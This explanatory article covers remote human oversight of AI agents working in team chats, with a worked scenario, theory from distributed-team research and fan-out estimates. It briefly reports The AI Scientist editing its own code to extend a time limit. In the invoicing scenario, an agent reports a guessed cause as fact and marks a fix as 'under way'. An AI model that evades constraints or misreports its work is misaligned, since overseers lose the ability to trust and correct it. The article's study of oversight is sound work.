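# Remote human oversight of AI agents that work in human teams

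## What it means to oversee an AI agent from a distance

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes a series of actions with software tools toward a goal. An agent told to "keep the bug list up to date" works out the steps, opens the files and accounts it needs, and carries out the steps, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Software companies now give agents accounts in the group chats, shared documents and code repositories that office teams already use. The people on those teams supervise the agents through a screen, often from another city, and often only when they happen to look.

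Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced one such agent in beta. It is a single shared participant in a channel of the chat program Slack, and anyone in the channel can give it a task. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes shared agents that run in ChatGPT or Slack, on a schedule or on request, and can file a ticket when they find a new problem. Microsoft opened early access to its Autopilot agent for some US customers in November 2026. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」* (2026) reports that Autopilot can watch channels in Microsoft's chat program Teams and take requests from its user's colleagues.

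Imagine a team of five people who maintain invoicing software for medical clinics. Hannah, in Melbourne, and Owen, in Leeds, answer customers' questions. Ruth leads the team from Leeds, and Farah and Dmitri write the code in Toronto. They share one AI agent, which reads the team's chat, edits shared documents and files reports in the bug tracker (the list of known faults and who is fixing them). At least one real team uses an agent for similar work. Anthropic's product page *Tag Claude in Slack* quotes a customer who calls the agent "our first responder for internal bugs".

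These five people and their agent have a shared workflow, meaning they use the same chats, files and task lists and depend on each other's output. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 experimental papers and sorted the teams partly by how their members depend on each other. Members may contribute separately to a common result, work one after another, trade work back and forth in pairs, or all work together as a unit. The invoicing team works mostly in sequence. When the agent files a bug, Farah starts the morning's work from that report, even if it is wrong. Hughes and Habli also found that the label "human-AI team" covered five different kinds of team. In one study, a person and an AI decided whom to admit to a building; in another, two people and an AI took aerial reconnaissance photographs. Results from either study may not apply to a team that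 works in a group chat.

### Monitoring and intervention

Oversight is monitoring an agent and intervening when needed, and the overseer is whoever does this. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a loop in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The overseer gathers information about the work, judges the risk, decides whether to act, and acts or leaves the work alone. Whatever the overseer does affects the work, and the loop starts again.

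Monitoring can be treated as a problem of detecting signals. The overseer looks for cues, which are any signals of what an agent is doing, has done or needs, and the evidence builds up until it justifies stepping in. Monitoring can fail because a cue never reaches the overseer, or because the overseer misses or misreads it. To intervene, the overseer needs the permission, skill and willingness to act, and there has to be some action that would still help.

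Gaube and colleagues, writing with high-risk uses such as radiology in mind, define oversight as a deliberate arrangement in which an organisation assigns and trains people to do it. This definition doesn't fit a group chat well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents ask their users for approval as they work, which blurs the line between user and overseer. Hannah became an overseer when the agent replied in her thread, though she had never taken on a supervisor's job. Microsoft (2026) counts more than 50 million agents registered since May 2026 in Agent 365, its system for managing them, and lists "who owns each agent" first among the questions it says this scale raises. According to Mynavi News, each Autopilot agent has a designated person responsible for it, but this doesn't determine who is watching the agent at eleven at night.

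A person overseeing an agent needs situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For Farah, this would mean noticing that the agent has assigned her a bug, understanding that the cause it gives is a guess, and anticipating that Owen will repeat the guess to a customer. She could easily notice the assignment without understanding that the cause is a guess or anticipating what Owen will do. Gaube and colleagues count situation awareness as part of the capacity to intervene, and they add that a person needs enough of it to take over safely from a failing system.

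### What effective oversight requires

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, name four requirements:

- Knowledge of the system: what the agent can and cannot do, and how it tends to fail.
- Observation of its actions, including the intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use behind a finished product.
- Control over it, for example limits on its tools and data, or actions that it may take only after a person confirms them.
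- Timely intervention: pausing, redirecting, undoing or shutting down before errors compound.

Passi and Singh argue mainly that the last of these depends on the other three. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Yet in the systems they observed, builders had put most of their effort into intervention and some into control. They attribute this to a confirmation prompt being easier to add than a usable account of what an agent did.

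They also explain why agents need more of this than older automation did. A person who gives an agent a goal also lets it choose the method, so the plan may not fit the goal, and the execution may not follow the plan. Their example is The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. The system should have made its experiments faster when they ran past a time limit, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead.

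Passi and Singh expect that as agents improve, failures will become rarer and therefore harder to catch, because people grow complacent about a system that is nearly always right. This is plausible, and it fits Gaube and colleagues' report that people sustain attention poorly during long passive watching. But the four requirements are a reasoned list of what overseers lack, drawn from earlier literature and fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The list is not backed by a measurement of how many more errors people catch once they have all four.

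### Before, during or after

A person can approve each step before it takes effect, watch the work with the power to step in, or review it afterwards.

A "human in the loop" usually means a person who approves each step an agent takes. OpenAI lets teams require permission before an agent edits a spreadsheet, sends an email or adds a calendar event. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this as the strongest and slowest form of control, but warns that approvers start to rubber-stamp requests as volume grows. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) likewise warns that review gets worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. A builder could make an agent stop at every step, so *Data Governance* seems to go too far in calling approval of each action "impossible by construction" for an agent on a long task. But a team that had to approve every file the agent opened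 would have little reason to use it. Approval therefore usually covers a short list of sensitive actions, and the approver sees only what the request contains. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value inside one of its steps.

A person who watches an AI agent and has the power to step in is "on the loop". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts this term from the researchers Baum and Laux, who hold that being on the loop differs in kind from being in it. A process with a person in the loop can't produce anything without that person's contribution, whereas a person on the loop stands outside a process that runs anyway and can prevent, change or override what it produces. Baum and Laux count only the second as oversight in the strict sense. In practice, work that needs approval stops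 when the approver goes home, while work that is only watched continues without the watcher. Watching also depends on vigilance, which fades, and, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes, on some signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

Reviewing afterwards means reading the finished work or the activity record (also called a trace), which logs the agent's steps. Reviewers can fit this around other work, but any harm has already happened by then, and the records are long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was given a trivia question about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

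Writers categorize these kinds of oversight differently. Passi and Singh count approval requests as real-time monitoring. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, adds two kinds of work done before the agent starts: setting its limits and drafting a plan with it. Both are forms of control, and most teams will combine them with the other kinds of oversight. The invoicing team requires approval for anything the agent sends to a customer. It doesn't require approval for bug reports or document edits, because nearly all are routine. Ruth reads through the activity record on Fridays.

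### Three senses of distance

First, the overseer may be somewhere else. Hughes and Habli call a team distributed when its members are far enough apart that they communicate mostly by computer. A team spread across Leeds, Toronto and Melbourne fits this definition well.

The overseer also checks on the agent only at intervals. Anthropic advertises an agent that can work on a project for hours or days while people do other things, and that can act unprompted if a team turns this on. After each absence, the overseer has to reconstruct what the agent did, and a mistake can spread before the overseer returns.

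The last sense has no close parallel in ordinary remote work. An overseer sees only the signals that somebody designed the agent's software to show. Slack lets developers build channels where a team can follow an agent's work, and tells them that they decide what the agent does and "how it shows its work". According to Anthropic's documentation, its Slack agent works in a temporary computing environment that the system discards once the conversation goes idle. Somebody who looks in the next day has the agent's messages, its finished work and whatever the system logged. Ruth and Owen share an office and can read each other's faces, but neither has a better view of the agent than Hannah does from Melbourne.

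Gaube and colleagues write that monitoring gets worse when cues are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems". The invoicing team runs into all three problems in a single day.

### One wrong bug report

1. It is 10:00 on Tuesday in Melbourne, and everyone in Leeds and Toronto has finished work. Hannah writes in the chat that a clinic's invoice export "has the dates wrong again". The agent searches the code, finds that Farah changed the date handling last week, and drafts a bug report that gives this change as the cause. In fact the export is fine. The clinic opened the file in a spreadsheet program set to American dates, which swapped the days and months. If bug reports needed approval, Hannah could have noticed at this point that nobody had asked the clinic how it opened the file. She could also have clicked "approve".

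2. The agent files the report and assigns it to Farah. It adds "exports show wrong dates, fix under way" to the team's list of known issues and posts a one-line confirmation in the thread. Hannah could follow the link and read the report. She has another customer waiting, and the message looks like good news.

3. At 09:00 in Leeds, Ruth glances at the agent's status display, the part of the screen that shows its current state. It shows eleven tasks completed and no errors. This is accurate, since every action did succeed. To find the mistake she would have to open the right task out of eleven and doubt it.

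4. An hour later a second clinic asks Owen about odd dates. He checks the list of known issues and replies that the fault is in the software. The document's edit history would have told him that the agent added the entry overnight and that no person had confirmed it.

5. At 09:00 in Toronto, Dmitri scrolls past the thread. He handled the same complaint in the spring and knows about the spreadsheet setting, which is what Hannah's "again" refers to. But a report exists and has Farah's name on it, so he moves on.

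6. Farah runs the export and gets correct dates. She could have stopped there. Instead she assumes that something is peculiar about this clinic's data and searches for it until noon, when she opens the activity record and discovers that the agent never ran an export at all. She writes to Hannah, for whom it is four in the morning.

7. At 09:00 on Wednesday in Melbourne, late Tuesday afternoon in Toronto, Hannah asks the clinic for a screenshot. Farah recognises the American date format and closes the report, almost a day after the agent filed it.

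Everyone on the team had a cue available, but more cues of the same kind might not have helped much. Hannah and Ruth learned from theirs that the agent had finished, which was true but irrelevant. Dmitri knew the answer, but the job was Farah's, and nothing on the screen connected his knowledge to her job. Only the activity record made it easy to recognise that the agent was guessing about the cause. Ruth would not read that record until Friday, and Farah opened it only after searching fruitlessly for at least two hours.

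Closing the report also leaves two copies of the error in place. On Wednesday morning Ruth deletes the entry from the list of known issues, and Owen writes to the second clinic again. Ruth then changes the agent's standing instructions to require it to reproduce a fault before naming a cause. She also requires approval for edits to the list, which gives the team one more request to answer each time.

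## What research on distributed human teams predicts

Researchers were studying teams that rarely meet long before any of those teams had an AI agent. Cramton (2001) wrote that the use of such teams had outpaced the understanding of how they work. In *From Human-Human Collaboration to Human-Agent Collaboration*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose to reuse this research by designing and studying agents as if they were remote human collaborators. Someone who works with an agent is in much the same position as remote colleagues, who share no physical surroundings, communicate almost entirely in words, and have to spell out what people in one room would see.

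Yao and colleagues concede that agents lack a body, lived experience and social accountability (having to answer to other people for what one does), and that they fail in unfamiliar ways, for example by fabricating citations. They call the analogy a "generative heuristic". Their paper is a plan for a workshop in April 2026 and contains no data. One of the workshop's aims is to find out whether the older theories apply to agents. The paper's value lies in the predictions that those theories yield, which need to be worked out one theory at a time.

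### Common ground and the cost of silence

Common ground is the knowledge that people working on a task share and know they share. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people build it. One person presents something, the other gives evidence of having understood, and they move on once both believe the understanding is good enough for their purpose. People look for positive evidence, such as an "uh huh", a fitting next remark or unbroken attention, rather than settling for an absence of complaints.

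A new colleague might have asked Hannah what she meant by "again". The agent instead posted a confirmation, which Hannah took as a fitting reply. Clark and Brennan note that people often check a reference by describing the same thing in other words. If the agent had asked "Do you mean the date handling that Farah changed last week?", Hannah would have had a specific claim to reject. People should therefore catch more misunderstandings when an agent restates a request before acting on it.

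The medium determines how much effort such checking takes. Clark and Brennan list eight properties of media, including whether the parties can see each other, whether messages arrive as they are produced, and whether anyone can reread them. They also list eleven "costs" that rise or fall with these properties. In a study by Cohen that they cite, tutors explained how to assemble a pump. On the telephone, tutors got the student to identify a part, waited for a "yep", and then said what to do with it. On a keyboard, they put the identification and the instruction into one message. Clark and Brennan attribute this to the greater effort of typing and of changing speakers. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* extends the point to email, where people also check understanding in larger instalments.

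An agent that works overnight is an extreme case of this. The invoicing team's agent finished every step before anyone in Leeds or Toronto could check the first.

In live conversation, people may take a gap before a reply to mean that the speaker has dropped out, or something worse, but in letters and email they hardly notice one. Clark and Brennan give the example of Romeo, who killed himself when the drugged Juliet didn't respond. A team chat can work like live conversation or like email. An agent that answers within seconds leads people to expect live conversation, but it may then say nothing for hours because it is working, has finished or has failed. People will probably misread that silence. On Tuesday the list showed "fix under way" while Farah was asleep and nobody was fixing anything, and Owen had no reason to doubt it. The theory doesn't predict whether people will more often mistake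 silence for progress or for failure, so a test should count both errors.

### Who, what and where

Workspace awareness is up-to-date knowledge of who is doing what, and where, in a shared workspace. In *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, Gutwin and Greenberg (2001) identified its components for groups of two to five people working at the same time on something like a whiteboard. They drew on earlier research and their own observations of tabletop tasks, offices and control rooms.

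People get this knowledge from other people's bodies, from objects, and from deliberate communication such as speech and pointing. When an airline captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing gear, the first officer sees the movement and knows that the captain has lowered it. Gutwin and Greenberg cite a study in which pilots spent over 60% of their time looking at their partner's display while the partner was using it. Objects provide similar information in the Calgary control centre, where a departures controller sees an aircraft's status change from "approaching" to "landed" and infers what the arrivals controller has done.

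An agent has no body to watch, although a builder can add a substitute such as a moving cursor (later experiments test these). The invoicing team has only objects and messages to go by. The table lists Gutwin and Greenberg's questions about the present, slightly reworded, and what the team's fairly ordinary chat agent shows for each while it works.

| | Question | What the team can see |
|---|---|---|
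| Who | Is anyone there? | The agent's name is in the member list, whether or not it is working |
| | Who is that? | Its name |
| | Who is doing that? | Clear for messages; for edits, only in the document's history |
| What | What is it doing? | A status display counts tasks as running or completed |
| | What goal is that part of? | Hannah's request, for anyone who finds the thread |
| | What object is it working on? | A link, once the report exists |
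| Where | Where is it working? | Nothing until an edit appears |
| | Where is it looking? | Only the activity record shows this |
| | What can it see? | Its permissions, on a settings page |
| | What can it change? | The same settings page |

The agent answers most of the "who" questions, some of the "what" questions and almost none of the "where" questions. On Tuesday, Ruth needed to know where the agent had looked, and her count of completed tasks didn't show that. This suggests that people will catch wrong conclusions more often if they can see what an agent has examined than if they can see its progress.

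Gutwin and Greenberg also list questions about the past, such as how an object came to be in its present state. Someone with time to read an activity record can answer most of these from it. *A Framework for Asynchronous Change Awareness* (Tam and Greenberg, 2004) extends the earlier framework to people who have to inspect the document itself to find out what has changed. The invoicing team's situation is closer to this than to working on a shared whiteboard.

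The framework does not cover what a colleague will do next, because knowing that takes inference. An agent might do better than a person at showing this, since it can post its plan before starting. But Passi and Singh warn that the agent may not follow the plan. Gutwin and Greenberg also caution that with any display of this kind, people may still fail to notice the information or may misinterpret it.

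### Ambiguous messages and lean media

Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, distinguish two problems that managers face. Uncertainty is a lack of information, which more data reduces. Equivocality means that there are several conflicting interpretations. People resolve it by talking until they agree on what the question is, and more data may make it worse.

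A rich medium can change someone's understanding quickly. Daft and Lengel rank face-to-face talk as the richest, followed by the telephone, personal letters and memos, impersonal documents and, last, numeric documents. They judge richness by how immediate the feedback is, how many cues the medium carries, how personal the message is and how varied its language is. A lean medium works well for standard data and for messages that everyone already understands, so they don't claim that richer is always better.

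"The dates are wrong again" was equivocal because it could mean either that the software wrote the wrong dates or that the clinic's spreadsheet displayed them wrongly. The agent treated it as a problem of missing information and searched the code. The team received the result in a written report, and Ruth received only the number eleven. Both are among the leanest media in the ranking. The theory implies that an agent which communicates only by text will do well on routine requests and badly on ambiguous ones, and that a short call between Hannah and Dmitri would have helped more than a longer report.

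The evidence for media richness theory is mostly about which media managers choose. *Message Equivocality, Media Selection, and Manager Performance* (Daft, Lengel and Trevino, 1987) reports a field study in which managers preferred rich media for ambiguous messages, and high performers matched the medium to the message more consistently. This doesn't show that the matching caused their better performance. A chat agent also fits the theory's ranking of media poorly, because it gives feedback as fast as a telephone call but offers hardly any cues besides words. If agents handle ambiguous requests well by asking quick questions, fast feedback matters more than the number of cues.

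### Social presence

Short, Williams and Christie introduced the concept of social presence, the sense that one is dealing with another social being, in a 1976 book. They defined it as "the degree of salience of the other person in the interaction" (quoted in TheorizeIt's *Social Presence Theory*). Media that carry more cues usually produce more social presence. The three authors relied largely on laboratory evidence and treated social presence as a property of the medium, according to a passage reproduced in Alex Cornell's *Social Presence Theory*.

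This makes the theory awkward to apply to agents. Dmitri and the agent write in the same chat, so a theory about media alone predicts the same social presence for both. If people treat a message from Dmitri differently from the same message from the agent, the cause has to be what they believe about the sender.

The theory suggests that giving an agent a face or a voice would make people feel more strongly that they were dealing with someone, but it gives no reason to expect them to notice when a bug report is wrong. *Distance Matters* (Olson and Olson, 2000) reports that for a long time studies found video improved people's satisfaction but not the quality of their work, except in negotiation. In a later study, pairs from different countries who spoke English as a second language had to reconcile two slightly different maps, and they did better with video than with sound alone. Olson and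 Olson's explanation is that each person could see whether the other had understood. A puzzled look on a person's face is evidence of confusion, but an agent's animated expression would be evidence of something only if its builder had tied it to what the agent was actually doing.

### Work that people cannot easily divide

Olson and Olson drew on more than ten years of laboratory and field studies. In the laboratory, over 70 groups of three people spent an hour and a half designing an automatic post office. Groups linked by audio and a shared editor produced worse designs than groups in one room. Groups that also had video produced designs as good as those made in one room, but spent more of their time clarifying things and organising the work. In the field, six software teams that shared a room produced twice as much per unit of staff time as their company's average. Olson and Olson interpret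 this cautiously because those teams had also learned a new method and had no other projects.

"Distance Matters" (Olson and Olson, 2000) concludes that remote work depends on common ground, loosely coupled work, readiness to collaborate and readiness to use the technology. Work is tightly coupled when its parts depend heavily on each other and people have to keep talking to resolve what is unclear. One example is diagnosing whether a mechanical failure comes from the manufacturing or the design. In the companies Olson and Olson studied, people who tried to do such work remotely used the technology less and less, and then reorganised so that each tightly coupled part stayed in one place.

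Deciding whether a fault lies in the invoicing software or in a clinic's spreadsheet is work of this kind. Teams may therefore give agents such diagnoses at first, then take them back and leave the agents with clearly bounded tasks. Ruth moved in this direction when she required the agent to reproduce a fault before naming a cause.

Olson and Olson also describe a successful case in which over 1,000 engineers at four main sites maintained one large telecommunications system. The system's structure had stayed mostly intact for more than a decade, and everyone knew who owned which part. Newcomers needed about two years to learn what the long-standing members knew. An agent joins a team without that experience and has only what its builders and the team have written down for it.

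For remote work in general, Olson and Olson recommend formal procedures that make responsibility clear and require people to acknowledge requests, as pilots do. Under such a rule, the invoicing team could not have listed the bug as "fix under way" until Farah had accepted it.

Later fieldwork supports only part of this account. *Does Distance Still Matter?* (2014) compared four ethnographic studies of global software development and found that common ground and readiness to collaborate still mattered. It questioned the claim about coupling, because closely coupled tasks encouraged remote workers to put in extra effort. Whether this carries over to agents depends on who makes the effort, since an agent's builders can instruct it to check in more often, but its human teammates would have to choose to do so.

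*A “Distance Matters” Paradox* (2022) reports a ten-month ethnography of a remote organisation whose teams collaborated very well internally but struggled to work across team boundaries. An agent that has learned one team's habits may cause little trouble within that team but much more when its reports go to another.

### Gu's delegation cues

The theories predict that people need explicit signals about a remote partner, but they don't specify what an agent's signals should contain. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes two signals, computed from Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes in which people compared two language models' answers to the same prompt. Gu sorted the prompts into 30 task types by similarity of meaning.

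The first cue is a win rate, meant to show how capable a model is at one type of task:

$$w_{m,c} = \frac{\text{comparisons of type } c \text{ that model } m \text{ won}}{\text{comparisons of type } c \text{ that included model } m}$$

The second is a tie rate, meant to warn that a type of task is ambiguous:

$$d_c = \frac{\text{comparisons of type } c \text{ that ended in a tie}}{\text{all comparisons of type } c}$$

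Suppose the collection holds 200 comparisons for the task type "explain a reported fault". Model A took part in 50 of them, winning 30, losing 12 and tying 8, so its win rate is 30/50 = 0.60. Model B won 22 of its 40, a win rate of 0.55. Across all models, 70 of the 200 comparisons were ties, so the tie rate is 70/200 = 0.35.

In Gu's procedure, the system first shows the user which task type it has chosen and lets the user correct it. It then assigns the model with the highest win rate, here A. If the tie rate exceeds a set threshold, say 0.30, the system adds safeguards, such as asking a clarifying question or having the second-best model, B, check the work. It explains its choice to the user and keeps a log. On Tuesday, a clarifying question to Hannah might have been enough if the system had put her message in a task type with a high tie rate.

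A busy reader might misread both the win rate and the tie rate. A win rate of 0.60 measures how often people preferred a model's answer to a rival's, but the preferred answer may still be wrong. Models may tie because a request was ambiguous or because both answered an easy question well, so Gu treats the tie rate as a sign of disagreement and not as a measure of difficulty. Both numbers describe a type of task, so neither could have shown that this particular report rested on a guess.

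Gu tested the cues only on stored comparisons. Adding the task type to a statistical model raised its accuracy in predicting a comparison's outcome from 54.1% to 54.8%. It also lowered the mean squared error in predicting a prompt's difficulty (on a scale of 1 to 10) from 2.567 to 2.463. These gains are small, and the comparisons covered single answers, not long tasks with tools. No one saw the cues at work, so it is unknown whether they would help people delegate better or catch more errors.

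### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike a remote colleague, an agent can keep a complete record of its steps and answer questions at any hour. Yao and colleagues count persistent memory that records the source of each item among the benefits that are hard to get in an all-human team. Farah learned at noon, from the agent's activity record, that it had guessed at the cause of the fault. If a colleague in Melbourne had made the guess, she would have had to wait for that person to wake up and admit it. An agent with access to the chat history could also have found Dmitri's complaint from the spring, if anyone had written about it there. These abilities weaken every prediction that depends on information being out of reach. They weaken the prediction about silence less, because people who misread a silence don't know that they have anything to look up.

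Reputation and shame, on the other hand, do not restrain an agent. Clark and Brennan's list of costs includes making a mistake, which can make a speaker look foolish, illiterate or impolite. They note that mistakes are harder to excuse in email, because the writer had the chance to revise. The agent had nothing to lose, so it lacked one reason a person would have had to check a guess before assigning Farah a bug, or to admit that it was a guess. Writing a long, polished report also takes an agent very little effort, while reading one takes a person as much as ever. Readers who are used to human colleagues may take the polish as a sign of care.

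In their research review *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view. They write that an AI cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions and may create false confidence by telling people what they expect to hear. They also write that an AI places less of a social and emotional burden on its teammates. This could help an overseer, who doesn't have to worry about embarrassing an agent by doubting its work.

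Olson and Olson's third condition, readiness to collaborate, concerns rewards. They describe a consultancy where staff did not share their best ideas through a new system because the firm paid them for outdoing each other. Such rewards mean nothing to an agent, but they still affect the people who work with it. If Hannah's employer judges her by how many customers she answers, she gains nothing by opening the agent's report.

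The analogy is therefore more reliable for the people who read an agent's messages than for the agent. People have the same trouble with missing cues whether a person or an agent wrote the message, but the theories' assumptions about effort, motive and embarrassment apply only to people.

### Predictions that evidence can test

The theories' authors wrote about people, so each prediction below extends their work and could fail without refuting it.

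| Prediction | Basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People misread an agent's silence | Cost of delay | People judge a silent agent's state as accurately as that of one that reports |
| People catch more misunderstandings when an agent restates a request before acting | Common ground | They catch no more than when it replies "done" |
| Seeing what an agent examined helps people catch wrong conclusions more than seeing its progress | Workspace awareness | Progress displays help as much |
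| Agents that use only text go wrong more often on ambiguous requests than on routine ones | Media richness | Error rates are similar |
| A face or voice increases social presence but does not help people find errors | Social presence | People find more errors when a face is the only thing added |
| Teams take ambiguous, tightly coupled work back from agents | *Distance Matters* | Teams keep assigning such work to agents, with good results |
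| Readers take a polished report as a sign of care | Cost of mistakes | Readers check polished and rough reports equally often |
| People rarely check an agent's work when their job does not reward it | Readiness to collaborate | Checking is as common with and without a reward |

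## How many agents one person can supervise

Engineers have estimated how many machines one person can direct at once. The estimate comes from theory about how people direct machines, which is separate from the research on how colleagues work together in distributed teams.

### Supervisory control

Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define supervisory control as a person starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, describes a system in which one computer communicates with the supervisor in language that suits people and passes instructions to one or more other computers that do the work, usually across some distance or delay. The supervisor plans the work, gives commands, monitors their execution, detects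 when a machine has failed or finished, intervenes, and learns from experience.

The invoicing team splits all of this among its members. Hannah gives commands, Farah discovers failures, and Ruth changes the agent's standing instructions afterwards. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists ways that supervising machines can alienate people from their work, including lost skills, misplaced trust and "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility". Dmitri showed a mild form of diffused responsibility when he scrolled past a report because it had Farah's name on it.

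### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can supervise at once without leaving any idle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it for robots from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person last attended to it. Interaction effort is roughly the time a person needs to get it working acceptably again. For office agents these can be called running time and intervention time:

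$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{running time} + \text{intervention time}}{\text{intervention time}} = \frac{\text{running time}}{\text{intervention time}} + 1$$

Suppose an agent runs for 12 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 3 minutes. Each agent then needs 3 minutes of the person's time in every 15, so the fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. The 1 is the agent that the person is helping while the other four run.

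Typing an instruction is usually a small part of an intervention. Olsen and Goodrich divide an intervention into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do, and expressing that as a command. They think understanding the situation probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots become. If the person in the example needs 2 extra minutes to recover the context, each intervention takes 5 minutes and the fan-out falls to 12/5 + 1 = 3.4, or three agents in practice.

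Even three agents may be too many, because someone who supervises the maximum number the formula allows is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying under 70% would allow three agents if each intervention takes 3 minutes, but only two if each takes 5.

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested a close variant of the formula on simulated robots that searched mazes. They gave people 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were active on average. Eight people competing for prize money kept 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way around nearby obstacles. The second figure rose to 9.1 with fewer obstacles in the maze, and fell to 4.0 with a lower-resolution display that forced people to scroll. A person's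 capacity therefore varies with the robots, the task and the screen.

### When several agents need help at once

The basic formula works only if agents need help at different times. Suppose all five agents in the example stop at 10:00. With 3-minute interventions, the last one waits 12 minutes for help. After that, no agent has to wait, because the first resumes at 10:03 and next needs help at 10:15, just as the person finishes with the fifth.

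If each intervention takes 5 minutes, the queue never clears. Helping all five agents once takes 25 minutes, during which each agent runs for 12 minutes, gets help for 5 and waits for 8. Running times also vary in practice, so a queue will form again even after it clears.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula:

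$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{running time}}{\text{intervention time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1$$

If agents that run for 12 minutes and need 5 minutes of help also wait 3 minutes on average, the fan-out is 12/(5 + 3) + 1 = 2.5. Waiting time includes time in the queue and time when an agent needs help but the person hasn't noticed.

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for help when the person supervising them was busy or hadn't noticed a problem. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones that had to strike targets on schedule, in two half-hour sessions. The wait averaged 35 seconds when the person was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the person had failed to notice the problem. Including these waits lowered the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four versions of the planning software people used.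 The 36% drop came from the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired by themselves unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so these percentages are rough.

One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users fixated on improving the schedule, lost track of the drones and ended up with long queues. A dashboard that predicts when agents will need attention could distract their overseer in the same way.

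### Errors that no agent reports

Fan-out applies to someone who has no other work and supervises similar agents whose tasks don't affect each other. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) add in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the model leaves out false alarms. Hannah has customers to answer, and an agent's needless questions would take up time that the estimate doesn't include.

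The most important assumption is that an agent stops or asks when it needs help. If a builder changes the agent in the example to guess whenever a request is ambiguous, and it then runs for 57 minutes between questions instead of 12, its fan-out rises from 5 to 57/3 + 1 = 20. The formula shows a fourfold gain, but the agent's work has probably become worse. By the same measure, the invoicing team's agent needed no supervision on Tuesday, because it asked for nothing and reported no errors.

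Olsen and Goodrich observed that a robot can move quickly towards its target and still be heading into a dead end. Their users often noticed this and stepped in before the robot detected any trouble. Those users were watching robots move around a map, whereas an agent's mistaken assumption about a spreadsheet doesn't appear on any screen that Ruth normally looks at.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes over when a system fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, in which a person must recognise that the system's behaviour is inadequate. Fan-out is an estimate for handover. Adding the time spent checking would roughly account for error detection. If the person in the first example spends 3 more minutes checking each stretch of work before the agent continues, the fan-out drops from 5 to 12/6 + 1 = 3. This calculation still doesn't measure how many errors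 the checks would catch.

### Seventy people and 3,000 robotaxis

Waymo's robotaxis get help from remote human assistants. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. In September, Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* put the fleet at over 3,800, but it repeated the February figure of 70 and wrongly described it as Waymo's entire staff of assistants. The February ratio is more reliable because both numbers are from the same date.

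The ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant isn't a fan-out, because some of the 3,000 vehicles are parked or charging at any moment and nobody outside the company knows how busy the assistants are. In an hour, 70 people can provide at most 70 hours of help, or 1.4 minutes per vehicle. Calculating how much of that time the cars use would require knowing how often they request help and how long each answer takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their assistants step in.

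The ratio is possible because the assistants do a narrow job. They don't monitor the cars continuously. A car sends a specific question, and the assistant gives advice that the car can reject. This is also the assistants' assigned job, and their driving history is checked before they do it. Hannah would have to answer an agent's questions between customers. A question might concern one clinic's billing arrangements, and she would have to reconstruct the case before answering. A car stuck in traffic is also easier to notice than a wrong entry in a list of known issues.

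Even so, the system ran into the queueing problem in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and Waymo paused the service. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software fault in the cars.

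The same could happen in an office if a shared database went down and every agent that depended on it requested help at once. Staffing for the average number of requests would not be enough. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages so that they would send fewer requests. This shortens the queue but also gives people fewer chances to catch mistakes.

Remote assistants can also give wrong answers. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

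### Levels of transparency

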